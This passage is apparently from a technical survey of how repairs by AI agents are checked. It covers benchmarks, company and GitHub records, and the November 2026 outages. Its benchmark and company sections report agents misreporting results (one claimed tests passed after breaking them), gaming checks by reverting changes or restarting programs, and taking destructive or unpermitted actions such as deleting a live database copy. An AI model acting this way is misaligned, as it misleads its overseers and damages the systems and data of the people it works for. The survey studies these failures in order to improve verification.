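Adding "fewer than 100 orders are waiting" to the predicate wouldn't help, because the restart makes that true by deleting the orders. The predicate has to check that the number of orders accepted equals the number sent plus the number waiting. Before the restart, the service had accepted 50,000 orders that day, sent 48,800 and kept 1,200 waiting, so the totals matched. Afterwards, it has sent 48,800 and has none waiting, so 1,200 are missing. The totals have to be stored outside the service, or the restart will erase them too.

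This invariant detects the loss only after it has happened. To prevent it, the agent needs a precondition, such as "the service has saved its queue to disk".

### Releasing a fix to a small share of traffic

A staged release, also called a canary release, gives the new version to some customers first, because customers do things nobody thought to test.

Small samples make this less reliable. If the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and a fix doubles that rate, we would expect 5 errors from the old version and 10 from the new one in 5,000 requests to each version, but both counts vary by chance. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

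| Requests to the new version | Alarm goes off at | Chance of a false alarm if the fix is harmless | Chance of catching the doubled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 errors | 13% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 10 errors | 3% | 54% |
| 20,000 | 30 errors | 2% | 96% |

With 5,000 requests and an alarm at 10 errors, the harmful fix gets through almost half the time. A lower threshold catches more harmful fixes but also stops more harmless ones. Only a larger sample improves both figures. A service with ten million requests a day that sends 1% of them to the new version collects a sample of 20,000 in about five hours, but a service with 100,000 requests a day would need 20 days. The smaller service could send half its traffic to the new version and finish in under ten hours, but any new fault could affect half its requests.

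Operators usually watch many measurements at once, which leads to more false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm, almost half of all harmless releases would set off at least one alarm. Errors also tend to come in clusters, for instance when one customer's program keeps retrying a failed request, and the Poisson calculation doesn't allow for that.

The length of the observation also matters for automatic reversal. The system in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* takes a snapshot before each risky change, watches the service for some seconds, and restores the snapshot if the service gets worse. If a service gets ten million requests a day, the new version handles only about 3,500 in 30 seconds, even when it receives all the traffic. That is enough to notice a crash, but not to reliably detect an error rate that doubles from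 0.1% to 0.2%.

A staged release also can't detect damage that doesn't show up as an error. The customers whose orders disappeared had all received a confirmation. Some repairs can't be limited to 1% of users. If an agent changes a database table that both versions use, the change affects everyone immediately.

### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison of a system before and after a change into a rule for repair agents. STRATUS works on services that run on Kubernetes, software that starts programs on a group of machines and replaces copies that fail. It has separate agents for detecting faults, diagnosing them, repairing them and undoing failed repairs.

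STRATUS gives the state of the system a severity score:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A service agreement is a promised level of performance, such as a maximum response time. The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. A repair then has three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
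2. The repair agent runs a batch of up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes them in reverse order.

In one example, the agent shuts down a faulty program, patches it and starts three new copies. Severity rises from 15 to 22 during the shutdown and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. With a bad patch, severity reaches 30, and STRATUS restores the original state, where severity was 15.

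Each batch either leaves severity no higher or is undone, so severity after a batch is never higher than it was when the repair began. This guarantee assumes that undoing a batch restores the old state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. It does not cover severity in the middle of a batch, when customers may notice the shutdown.

The guarantee covers only what the score measures. The restart that erased 1,200 orders would lower the score, so STRATUS would keep it. Because the score is a sum, a repair that clears three alerts but breaks one service agreement can still pass. The rule can also reject good repairs, for example when an unrelated fault raises the severity while the agent is working.

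In the experiments, being able to undo and try again made a large difference. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to nine retries, undoing each failed attempt | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

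The sample is small and the model is old, but the gap between nine and three is wide. Failed repairs apparently left the system harder to fix. STRATUS solved 69% of the problems, compared with 46% for the best competing agent.

### What the benchmarks count as a repair

All these success rates depend on the benchmark's own conditions for success. AIOpsLab and a similar benchmark, ITBench, start a demonstration application on Kubernetes, introduce a fault and let an agent work on it. Several later benchmarks are more demanding. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds harder faults and distracting minor problems. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether repairs last and whether agents clean up after themselves. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which has the newest results, also checks for damage done by the repair.

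| Benchmark | What counts as a repair | Result | What the condition omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | STRATUS: 9 of 13 problems | Lost data, and whether the repair lasts |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | STRATUS: 9 of 18 problems | Whether the fault is gone |
| SREGym | The fault is gone, and the system is healthy | 40.4% to 78.5% of 90 problems, depending on the agent | Damage elsewhere in the system |
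| InfraBench | The system passes every check for its task | Best agent: 77.8% of attempts | Durability or cleanup, on tasks without such checks |
| Incident-Arena | The service works under load, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, and protected data is intact | Best agent: 64.3% of attempts | Damage that appears after the three-minute test |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ.

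ITBench shows that a weak condition can greatly inflate a score. In eight of its 18 problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing programs one by one. The benchmark had attached each fault to a particular running copy, so the fault disappeared with that copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work in reality, where a wrong setting would remain after the restart. Clark and colleagues point out that a simple loop restarting everything would solve the same number of problems. They also note that in AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could find the program that causes the fault and switch it off.

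SREGym introduces real defects, such as a wrong network port, and hides the software that introduces them. Its checks cover users' requests as well as the state of the cluster. Agents that had diagnosed the fault correctly repaired it 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and on whether there were distracting problems. Agents with a wrong diagnosis still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time. Some noticed that the problem persisted and corrected themselves. Others applied a standard remedy for the symptom without understanding the cause, so a pass in SREGym doesn't show that the agent knew what was wrong.

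Some of its problems also show why a predicate needs to cover a period of time. In one, a program waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retries up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes thousands of requests time out at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the original cause is gone. A check during a lull could pass shortly before the system fails again, so Clark and colleagues recommend watching the system long enough to tell whether it has recovered or relapsed.

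### After the alert has cleared

InfraBench and Incident-Arena measure how often a repair that seems to work turns out to be incomplete or harmful.

Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, such as recovering a damaged database. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup, such as closing the incident record. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not be typical. One task was based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer had a trust relationship with the others. Some agents restored that relationship but made another server unreachable.

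Agents in Incident-Arena had an hour to repair a realistic application, such as an online shop. The benchmark then ran ordinary traffic for three minutes and compared speed and errors with those of the healthy system. It also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had changed only what the task allowed. The researchers designed these checks to catch shortcuts such as emptying a queue. For every task, they confirmed that a known-good repair passes and that doing nothing fails, which rules out a check that accepts or rejects everything.

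The best result, 64.3%, came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Across all ten models, agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of these still failed. In 340 of them, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered, often because a backlog was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records. Another 329 failed a safety check, typically because the agent had fixed the fault and then made another change that broke something. For example, 38 agents raised a connection limit beyond its safe maximum after setting it correctly.

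Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test the repair under load and then leave it alone. This advice seems sensible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because an agent that sees signs of trouble is more likely to keep making changes.

In 782 of the benchmark's 1,948 failures, or 40%, a change that was in place when the agent finished didn't survive a restart or a repeat of the fault. A loop that stopped at the first healthy reading could accept many of these repairs. 448 failures involved a change that the task didn't permit. The agents couldn't see the checks, so some of these may have been reasonable repairs that failed because the checks were too strict.

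*SRE-Marathon* adds a baseline in which nobody intervenes. Each run introduced about 60 overlapping faults in an hour, and Tian and colleagues counted the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. Seven of 19 set-ups, including one that used fixed rules and no language model, had more of these requests than the baseline, and the worst had 50% more. No set-up repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

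These conditions were unusually hard, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and the researchers used inexpensive models. Each figure also averages only three runs. An operator could still use the same baseline to find out whether an agent does more good than harm.

Human experts still seem to be far ahead of automated systems at repairing database problems. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

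### What can't be undone

Undoing a repair works best when the repair changes settings. Kubernetes keeps a written description of how each program should run, so STRATUS can save the description before a change and restore it later. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

A description of a program doesn't include what the program holds in memory. If an agent deletes a running copy of the order service, STRATUS can start a new one from that description, but any orders waiting in memory are lost. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems may need more than a simple undo.

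Several kinds of effect are difficult or impossible to reverse:

- **Deleted data.** In InfraBench, one agent deleted a live copy of a database's contents, and another wiped a whole machine to make it rejoin its group. Data like this is recoverable only if another copy exists.
- **Sent messages.** An agent can't recall an email or a text message. It can only send a correction.
- **Payments.** A shop can refund a duplicate charge, but the customer may already have gone overdrawn.
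- **Exposed secrets.** Operators can change a leaked password but can't make someone forget what they have already read.

Even inspecting a system can destroy data. One InfraBench task used SQLite, a database that first writes recent changes to a separate log. Opening the damaged database could make SQLite process the log and discard the information needed for recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations did this in at least one attempt. A rule restricting only commands that write data would probably have allowed it.

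*UndoBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from faults in the middle of a task, describes a case where a payment service charges the customer but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only that the request timed out. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice. A precondition such as "no payment exists for this order" would prevent that, if the agent can look up past payments.

Rolling back can also lose data. If an agent restores a database to its state from an hour ago, it removes every order placed since then. The snapshot has to be recent, or somebody has to save the newer orders and add them back.

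*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance and identifying irreversible actions before the agent is allowed to take them. For a repair loop, this means a person should approve such actions first, because a check run afterwards can detect the damage but can't undo it.

### Accepting changes to an agent's own software

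The software around a language model, called its harness, supplies the model's tools, controls what the model sees and determines when a task is finished. The harness can also have faults. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, which finds these faults in the records of failed tasks and writes patches for them.

In one example, an agent had to request a payment through an app but left out the recipient's email address. The harness hid the error message, recorded the step as a success and let the agent finish. HarnessFix proposed a goal predicate, a rule that the agent may finish only when there is evidence that the payment request exists. This rule replaced a check on whether the command had run.

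HarnessFix tests each patch on a separate set of validation tasks. It accepts the patch if the targeted fault occurs less often and the number of previously solved tasks that now fail stays within a limit. The paper gives no figure for that limit. STRATUS accepts or rejects a repair on a live system, where the repair may already have done lasting damage. HarnessFix tries patches on benchmark tasks first, so it can discard a bad one with little harm.

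Some tolerance for regressions is reasonable here because agents don't behave the same way every time. If a harness has solved 20 tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, about two will fail on the next run even if nothing has changed. A rule that allowed no regressions would reject many good patches. But a fixed limit counts all regressions equally, so a patch that breaks a security check could pass as easily as one that breaks an answer's formatting.

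The researchers measured the final results on a further set of tasks that HarnessFix hadn't used to choose patches. The figures are for GPT-5 mini:

| Benchmark | Original harness | HarnessFix without the validation step | Full HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 43.3% | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.3% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld (tasks in apps) | 36.7% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
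| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 17.6% | 24.5% | 26.5% |

The validation step added between 2.0 and 6.1 percentage points. It helped least on Terminal-Bench, which had only 17 validation tasks. If the original harness solved these at the same rate as the final test tasks, it solved about three of them. A patch could then break many other abilities without causing a visible regression.

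## Records from companies, public repositories and maintainers

Most benchmarks test agents on faults selected in advance. Companies and open-source projects have records of agents working on whatever broke. In these records, the people responsible for the code decided whether to accept each patch. The records show problems that benchmarks leave out, such as a fix that arrives after somebody else has repaired the fault.

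In other ways these records are weaker evidence. People choose which jobs to give an agent, so agents' changes and human changes differ in more than who wrote them. Companies publish only part of what they measure. No record contains the errors that nobody has noticed. A patch that breaks a rarely used feature counts as a success until a user complains or the patch causes an outage.

### Meta's Engineering Agent

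Meta's use of automated repair goes back to SapFix, which Marginean, Bader and colleagues described in 2019, when the company was called Facebook. SapFix proposed fixes for crashes found by an automatic testing tool, and engineers decided whether to use them. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) describe its successor, the Engineering Agent, in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*. The agent starts from failing tests, which can have almost any cause.

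When a test fails in Meta's code, a rule-based program tries to find the change that broke it and opens a task for the engineer responsible. An AI agent, which runs on Meta's Llama models, then searches the code, edits it and runs the failing test. Static analysis reports errors after each edit so the agent can correct them. An engineer reviews the finished patch only after it makes the failing test pass and clears both a quality check by a second language model and the company's wider automatic tests.

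Given 123 past test failures, Meta's agent made the failing test pass in 28.5% of cases without feedback, 34.1% with static analysis, 43.9% with test results and 42.3% with both. The last two figures differ by two tasks, and Meta chose to use both kinds of feedback because the agent ran into fewer errors while working. With test feedback, the agent could run the same test that decided its score, so these figures don't show how many patches were correct.

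Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and added 405 to the main code, which is 31.5% of the reviewed patches and 25.5% of all those published.

Engineers turned down or ignored most patches that had passed every automatic check, but many of those patches may have been correct. Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 comments from engineers, and 47 comments were about tests that were already fixed or failed only now and then. Another 19 described patches that were partly right and still useful. Engineers sometimes landed such a patch because it was better than the existing code, so a landed patch wasn't necessarily correct.

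Some comments describe side effects that the checks had missed. One patch would have removed a setting that a program still used. In another case, the agent edited an unrelated project and broke its tests, but reported that they had passed. The agent also sometimes made a test pass by undoing the change that had broken it, when it should have updated the test. Meta added a check that flags patches resembling such a reversal.

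The language model that judged patch quality helped only slightly. Engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge discarded 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones. Maddila and colleagues stress that 87% of the discarded patches were unacceptable, but so were 77% of all the patches. Of the patches the judge kept, 29% were acceptable, compared with 23% of the full set.

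After an engineer lands a patch, the system confirms that the test now passes and closes the task. The paper does not report how many faults the 405 landed patches later caused.

### Tests that Meta writes for a single change

Meta has since worked on tests meant to find such faults before a change lands. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes two uses of generated tests. A hardening test passes at the time a tool generates it and protects against later mistakes. A catching test is meant to fail on the change under review, revealing a mistake in it.

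Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that writes catching tests for changes that look risky. A language model infers the purpose of a change from its title, summary and code, and lists ways the change could go wrong. It then writes versions of the old code that contain those mistakes, and tests that pass on the old code but fail on these versions. The system runs the tests on the real change, and a failure shows that the change altered the old code's behaviour.

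A failing test may reflect a change the engineer intended, because the tests can only judge the new code against the old version. The team therefore used rules and language models to discard the least promising failures, which reduced human checking by about 70%. When a failure still looked suspicious, the team told the engineer how the behaviour had changed, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asked whether this was intended.

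The system produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes. Meta's older tools, which write tests without seeing the change, did so for 1.6% to 3.6%. The team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious failures, and eight confirmed a bug. Four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers needed only a few minutes to confirm that a change was intended.

Xin and Reiss's idea of asking a person when there is no fixed version to compare with therefore looks practical, since the engineer can answer the question without reading a test. A repair loop could ask the same question about an agent's patch. However, eight bugs are a small sample, and Becker and colleagues could not count the bugs their tests missed.

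### Google's filters for bugs and patches

Google's researchers have tried to spare engineers from reading bad patches. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, put one filter before the company's repair agent and another after it:

- **The bug filter** is a language model that reads the bug report and estimates whether the agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't try.
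- **The patch filter** starts with the build and the existing tests. A language model then writes a specification of a good fix from the bug report and the original code, without seeing the developers' fix. In a separate step, the model judges the patch against this specification and gives a confidence score.

The researchers tested both on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to fix each bug 20 times, and a patch counted as successful if it passed a held-out reproduction test.

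| Filters in use | Bugs left | Chance that a patch passes the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter | 39 | 21% |
| Bug filter, then patches that the judge approves | 33 | 29% |
| Bug filter, then the quarter of patches with the highest scores | 25 | 35% |
| Bug filter, then the tenth of patches with the highest scores | 12 | 53% |

Without the bug filter, the success rate was 14% using only the build and existing tests. Adding the judge's approval raised it to 16%, and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth raised it to 29%.

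Both filters discard many good repairs. The paper's percentages imply that the agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, and that the bug filter declined 30 of those 47. With one attempt per bug, the agent would fix about 20 bugs without the filter and about eight with it. When a patch passes the held-out test, the patch filter's judge approves it 54% of the time on average, and the patch reaches the highest-scoring tenth only 16% of the time.

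At the strictest setting, an engineer reads about two patches for each good one instead of nine, but sees good patches for only about six bugs. This may suit a company whose engineers have little time for review. The 53% is also very uncertain because only 12 bugs are left.

One wrong patch passed the patch filter even at the strictest setting used. According to the bug report, amounts should have no decimals in one particular situation, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The specification also omitted the restriction, so the patch met the specification. As with the free-delivery rule, the patch and the check were based on the same misreading.

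The study also covers 198 crashes, all caused by a missing value, that the agent tried to repair in live use. Code owners judged the patches, and the researchers judged any that no owner had reviewed. Among patches that passed the build and tests, they found 38% acceptable, compared with 62% of the highest-scoring tenth.

For 50 older bugs that sanitizers had found, only half the patches that passed the reproduction test were acceptable. The judge did not improve the results for data races, in which two threads use the same data at the same time without coordination. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that some patches added a lock that stopped the race but made other threads wait too long, a delay that a reproduction test for the race wouldn't reveal.

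### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Public projects give a wider view than a single company. On the code-hosting site GitHub, contributors propose a change as a pull request, and a project's maintainers merge or close it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that the AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, which its creators identified from account names, labels and commit data. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 requests to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. These requests date from late 2024 to July 2025, so they come from models well behind current ones.

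*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports how often projects' automatic checks passed on AI agents' pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports how many agent pull requests maintainers merged.

| Agent | Check runs that succeeded | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 94.4% of 180 | 82.6% |
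| GitHub Copilot | 93.3% of 14,179 | 43.0% |
| Devin | 77.4% of 43,852 | 53.8% |
| Cursor | 72.4% of 3,031 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 64.9% of 37 | 59.0% |

Copilot's changes rarely failed a check, but maintainers merged a smaller share of them than of any other agent's, so passing the checks was not enough to get a change merged. Part of the difference in merge rates between agents probably comes from how people use them, because a maintainer is more likely to merge a change that the agent's user has already read and corrected.

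The check results include no human rate for comparison, and a check can fail because of a project's own configuration. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found a success rate of about 75% in a different selection of 99,930 runs. Shah and colleagues also found that checks failed more often in projects with more agent requests. They suggest that agents may be the cause, but busier projects may run stricter checks.

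For bug fixes alone, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 65.0% of 8,106 pull requests and that 26.1% were closed without being merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a much higher rejection rate, 46.4%, mainly because it leaves out Codex, which had the highest merge rate.

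A closed pull request doesn't always contain a bad fix. Among the closed fixes, 18.1% had failed tests and 15.3% were wrong or incomplete, but for 22.1%, another request had already solved the problem. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 requests read by hand, concludes that merge decisions alone can't measure an agent's ability. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of the rejected requests.

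A merge is weak evidence too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' requests had no recorded human review. Even with review, the merged version may differ from the agent's original submission. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 45.1% of 475 merged agent requests changed before merging, and 47.7% of those revisions fixed bugs. Human requests needed revision nearly as often (41.5%).

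### Later fixes and broken callers

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged changes for 30 days to see which ones needed repair. They looked for later fixes in the same project that edited at least one of the same files, then used a language model to classify whether each fix repaired a problem the earlier change had introduced. One of the researchers checked 60 of the model's positive classifications and found 54 correct.

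Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes and 2.34% of 4,063 human changes needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Comparing changes within projects is valuable because projects differ so much in their code and habits. *VeeReview* (2026) points out that two other AIDev studies lack this comparison.

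This comparison still doesn't control for the kind of task. Working habits may also matter, since the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes. Someone using an agent can easily open a second small request, while a developer working without one might include the repair in the next piece of work. Both rates are lower limits, because the method misses fixes that came after 30 days or touched only other files. It may also miss reverts, which withdraw a change without repairing it, if they aren't labeled as fixes.

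Within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix, even after adjustment for the number of files. This fits the earlier calculation that a patch was more likely to be wrong if it passed only after many attempts.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no such disadvantage for agents. It traced fixed bugs back to the changes that had introduced them, and found that agents' merged requests contained such a change slightly less often than human ones. Size may explain some of this difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite evidence that agents' requests are smaller, which leaves fewer lines that could contain a bug. The two studies don't settle whether agents' merged changes are more faulty than human ones, but neither found a large difference.

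A change can also break other programs that call the code. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched Python projects for changes that could do this, such as removing a public function or altering its parameters. The table gives the share of edited files with at least one such change.

| Purpose of the change | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
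| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Better performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Restructuring without new behaviour | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine maintenance | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Overall, the rate was 3.45% for agents and 7.40% for humans. By this measure, agents did better on bug fixes but worse on restructuring, which should not affect existing callers.

The two groups are not closely matched. The human requests changed about 36 files each on average and the agents' requests about five, so a few very large human requests could strongly influence the result. Ferdous and colleagues also measured only what might break. They didn't check whether any program used the altered functions, and their method can't detect when a function keeps its name and parameters but returns something different. The defensive patch for PHP's range() made this kind of change.

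### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

Most of these public records don't include the maintainer's reasons for accepting or refusing a patch. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a more controlled review. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

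The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the scores from SWE-bench's tests. Without the adjustment, they were 35 points lower. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment, which divides by 0.68, gives the true share of mergeable patches only if maintainers accept good patches from models and people at the same rate and never accept a bad one.

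The maintainers chose a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke other code. Many had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. A patch refused for quality may still work correctly, so METR's result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% to 31% wrong patches for other agents.

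Unlike in normal work, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor could. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

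The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were leading at their release.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed SWE-bench's tests. In a small check, this was wrong for one of 27 issues. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that such tests can be too strict, so the maintainers' scores may be somewhat too low. The assumption doesn't affect the share of passing patches that maintainers refused.

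### How often human judges agree

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged, so their verdicts must vary too. Changes in a project's standards and the lack of automatic checks may explain some of these rejections.

People also disagree about whether a patch is correct. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 developers judged 189 patches, with five judges for each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 (62%). Most of the patches were probably clear cases and a smaller number divided the judges, though the same result would arise if every judge had an independent chance of about 9% of departing from the usual verdict on each patch.

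An audit with one judge per patch cannot reveal such disagreements. The judges disagreed on 71 patches in this set, so the measured share of wrong patches could change by up to 38 percentage points depending on how auditors count those 71. Wu and colleagues recommend recording disagreements and allowing "uncertain" as a verdict, as Wang and colleagues did when they manually inspected PatchDiff's results.

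## Incident reports and surveys: fixes that caused failures

Maintainers usually judge a patch before anyone depends on it. An incident report starts from a failure in a running system and traces it back to the change that caused it, so it can reveal side effects that both the checks and the reviewers missed. Incident reports can't show how often fixes fail, because they don't cover the fixes that worked.

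In November 2026, several large US organisations had serious outages within about a week, and commentators soon blamed AI. They often treated three different claims as one: that AI had found flaws in the organisations' software, that rushed patches for those flaws caused some of the failures, and that AI had written the patches. Some evidence supports the first two claims for some of the outages, but none so far supports the third.

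### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed first, on 12 November. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures in the US for more than four hours. The following week, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, and the National Security Agency lost a classified network.

The evidence that patches caused the outages is strongest for the banks and the NSA. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the outages at both to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed sources. They said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing, and that the patches were for flaws found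 by AI. The two accounts may not be independent, since Warner's staff could have heard about the same conversations.

Other officials were more cautious. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the causes as still unclear. The Director of National Intelligence told a House committee that there was no indication the outages were related. Bad patches could still explain unrelated outages, because several organisations could each install a different one in the same week.

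The FAA blamed old equipment and a flood of data. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the agency's figure of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The agency was still looking for the source of the flood days later, so a faulty update may have caused it, but nothing published points to one.

| Outage | AI found the flaw | A patch caused the failure | AI wrote the patch |
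|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | No evidence | Yes, according to Microsoft: a fix from July | Microsoft denies that AI or agents were involved in the incident |
| FAA | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Banks | Unnamed sources | Warner's office and unnamed sources | No evidence |
| NSA network | Unnamed sources | Warner's office and unnamed sources | No evidence |

The phrase "AI-driven patches", which Forlini uses to describe the Washington Sun's report, causes some of the confusion. The sources were talking about patches for flaws that AI had found, but the phrase could also mean patches that AI wrote. There is good evidence that AI is creating work for people who patch software. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff.

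On 13 November, Microsoft wrote that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed a network capacity upgrade, in a statement reprinted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Two days later, in its preliminary incident report, the company instead traced the failure to the July fix. Woodruff takes the denial to rule out AI-written code, but Microsoft's statement doesn't mention who or what wrote the July fix.

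### Microsoft's July fix

The fix was a Windows change that Microsoft made only for its network gateway servers, which connect users to Exchange Online and many other services. It passed load testing and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

It contained a fault known as lock contention. A lock lets only one thread at a time use shared data, while the others wait. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the waiting could use up a server's processors and memory, and that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

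On 12 November, three ordinary conditions coincided. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved its traffic onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were out of service, and US traffic reached its daily peak. Servers began to lock up, and an automatic system moved their traffic to the healthy ones, which locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If the load was evenly spread, each remaining server would have faced about five times its usual share. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the barriers meant to keep a failure within one region didn't work.

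Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing servers to an unrelated fault from the day before, but its final report, Microsoft (2026), attributes them to planned maintenance.

The fix was months old, so engineers could no longer roll it back quickly and had to write a new update that restored the earlier code. Restarted servers failed again under the built-up traffic, so the engineers took large groups of servers out of service, updated them and brought them back gradually. The incident officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

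### The missing load test

Microsoft's laboratory tests missed the fault because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). These differences matter because the lock limits how many requests a server can handle, however many cores it has. If each request held the lock for a hypothetical 20 microseconds, a server could handle no more than 50,000 requests a second.

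A laboratory machine with 16 cores, each able to process 2,000 requests a second, can handle at most 32,000. Its processors are fully busy before the lock becomes a problem, so the test passes. A production machine with 64 cores should handle 128,000, but the lock limits it to 50,000. The next table shows what happens to these larger machines if each normally receives 40,000 requests a second at peak.

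| Situation | Requests per server each second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peak | 40,000 | Works |
| Teams traffic added | 45,000 | Works |
| 14% of servers missing | 46,500 | Works |
| Both together | 52,300 | About 2,300 more requests waiting every second |
| Both, after a tenth of the remaining servers fail | 58,100 | About 8,100 more waiting every second |

Real contention can be worse than this, because processors competing for a lock waste time that they could have spent on requests.

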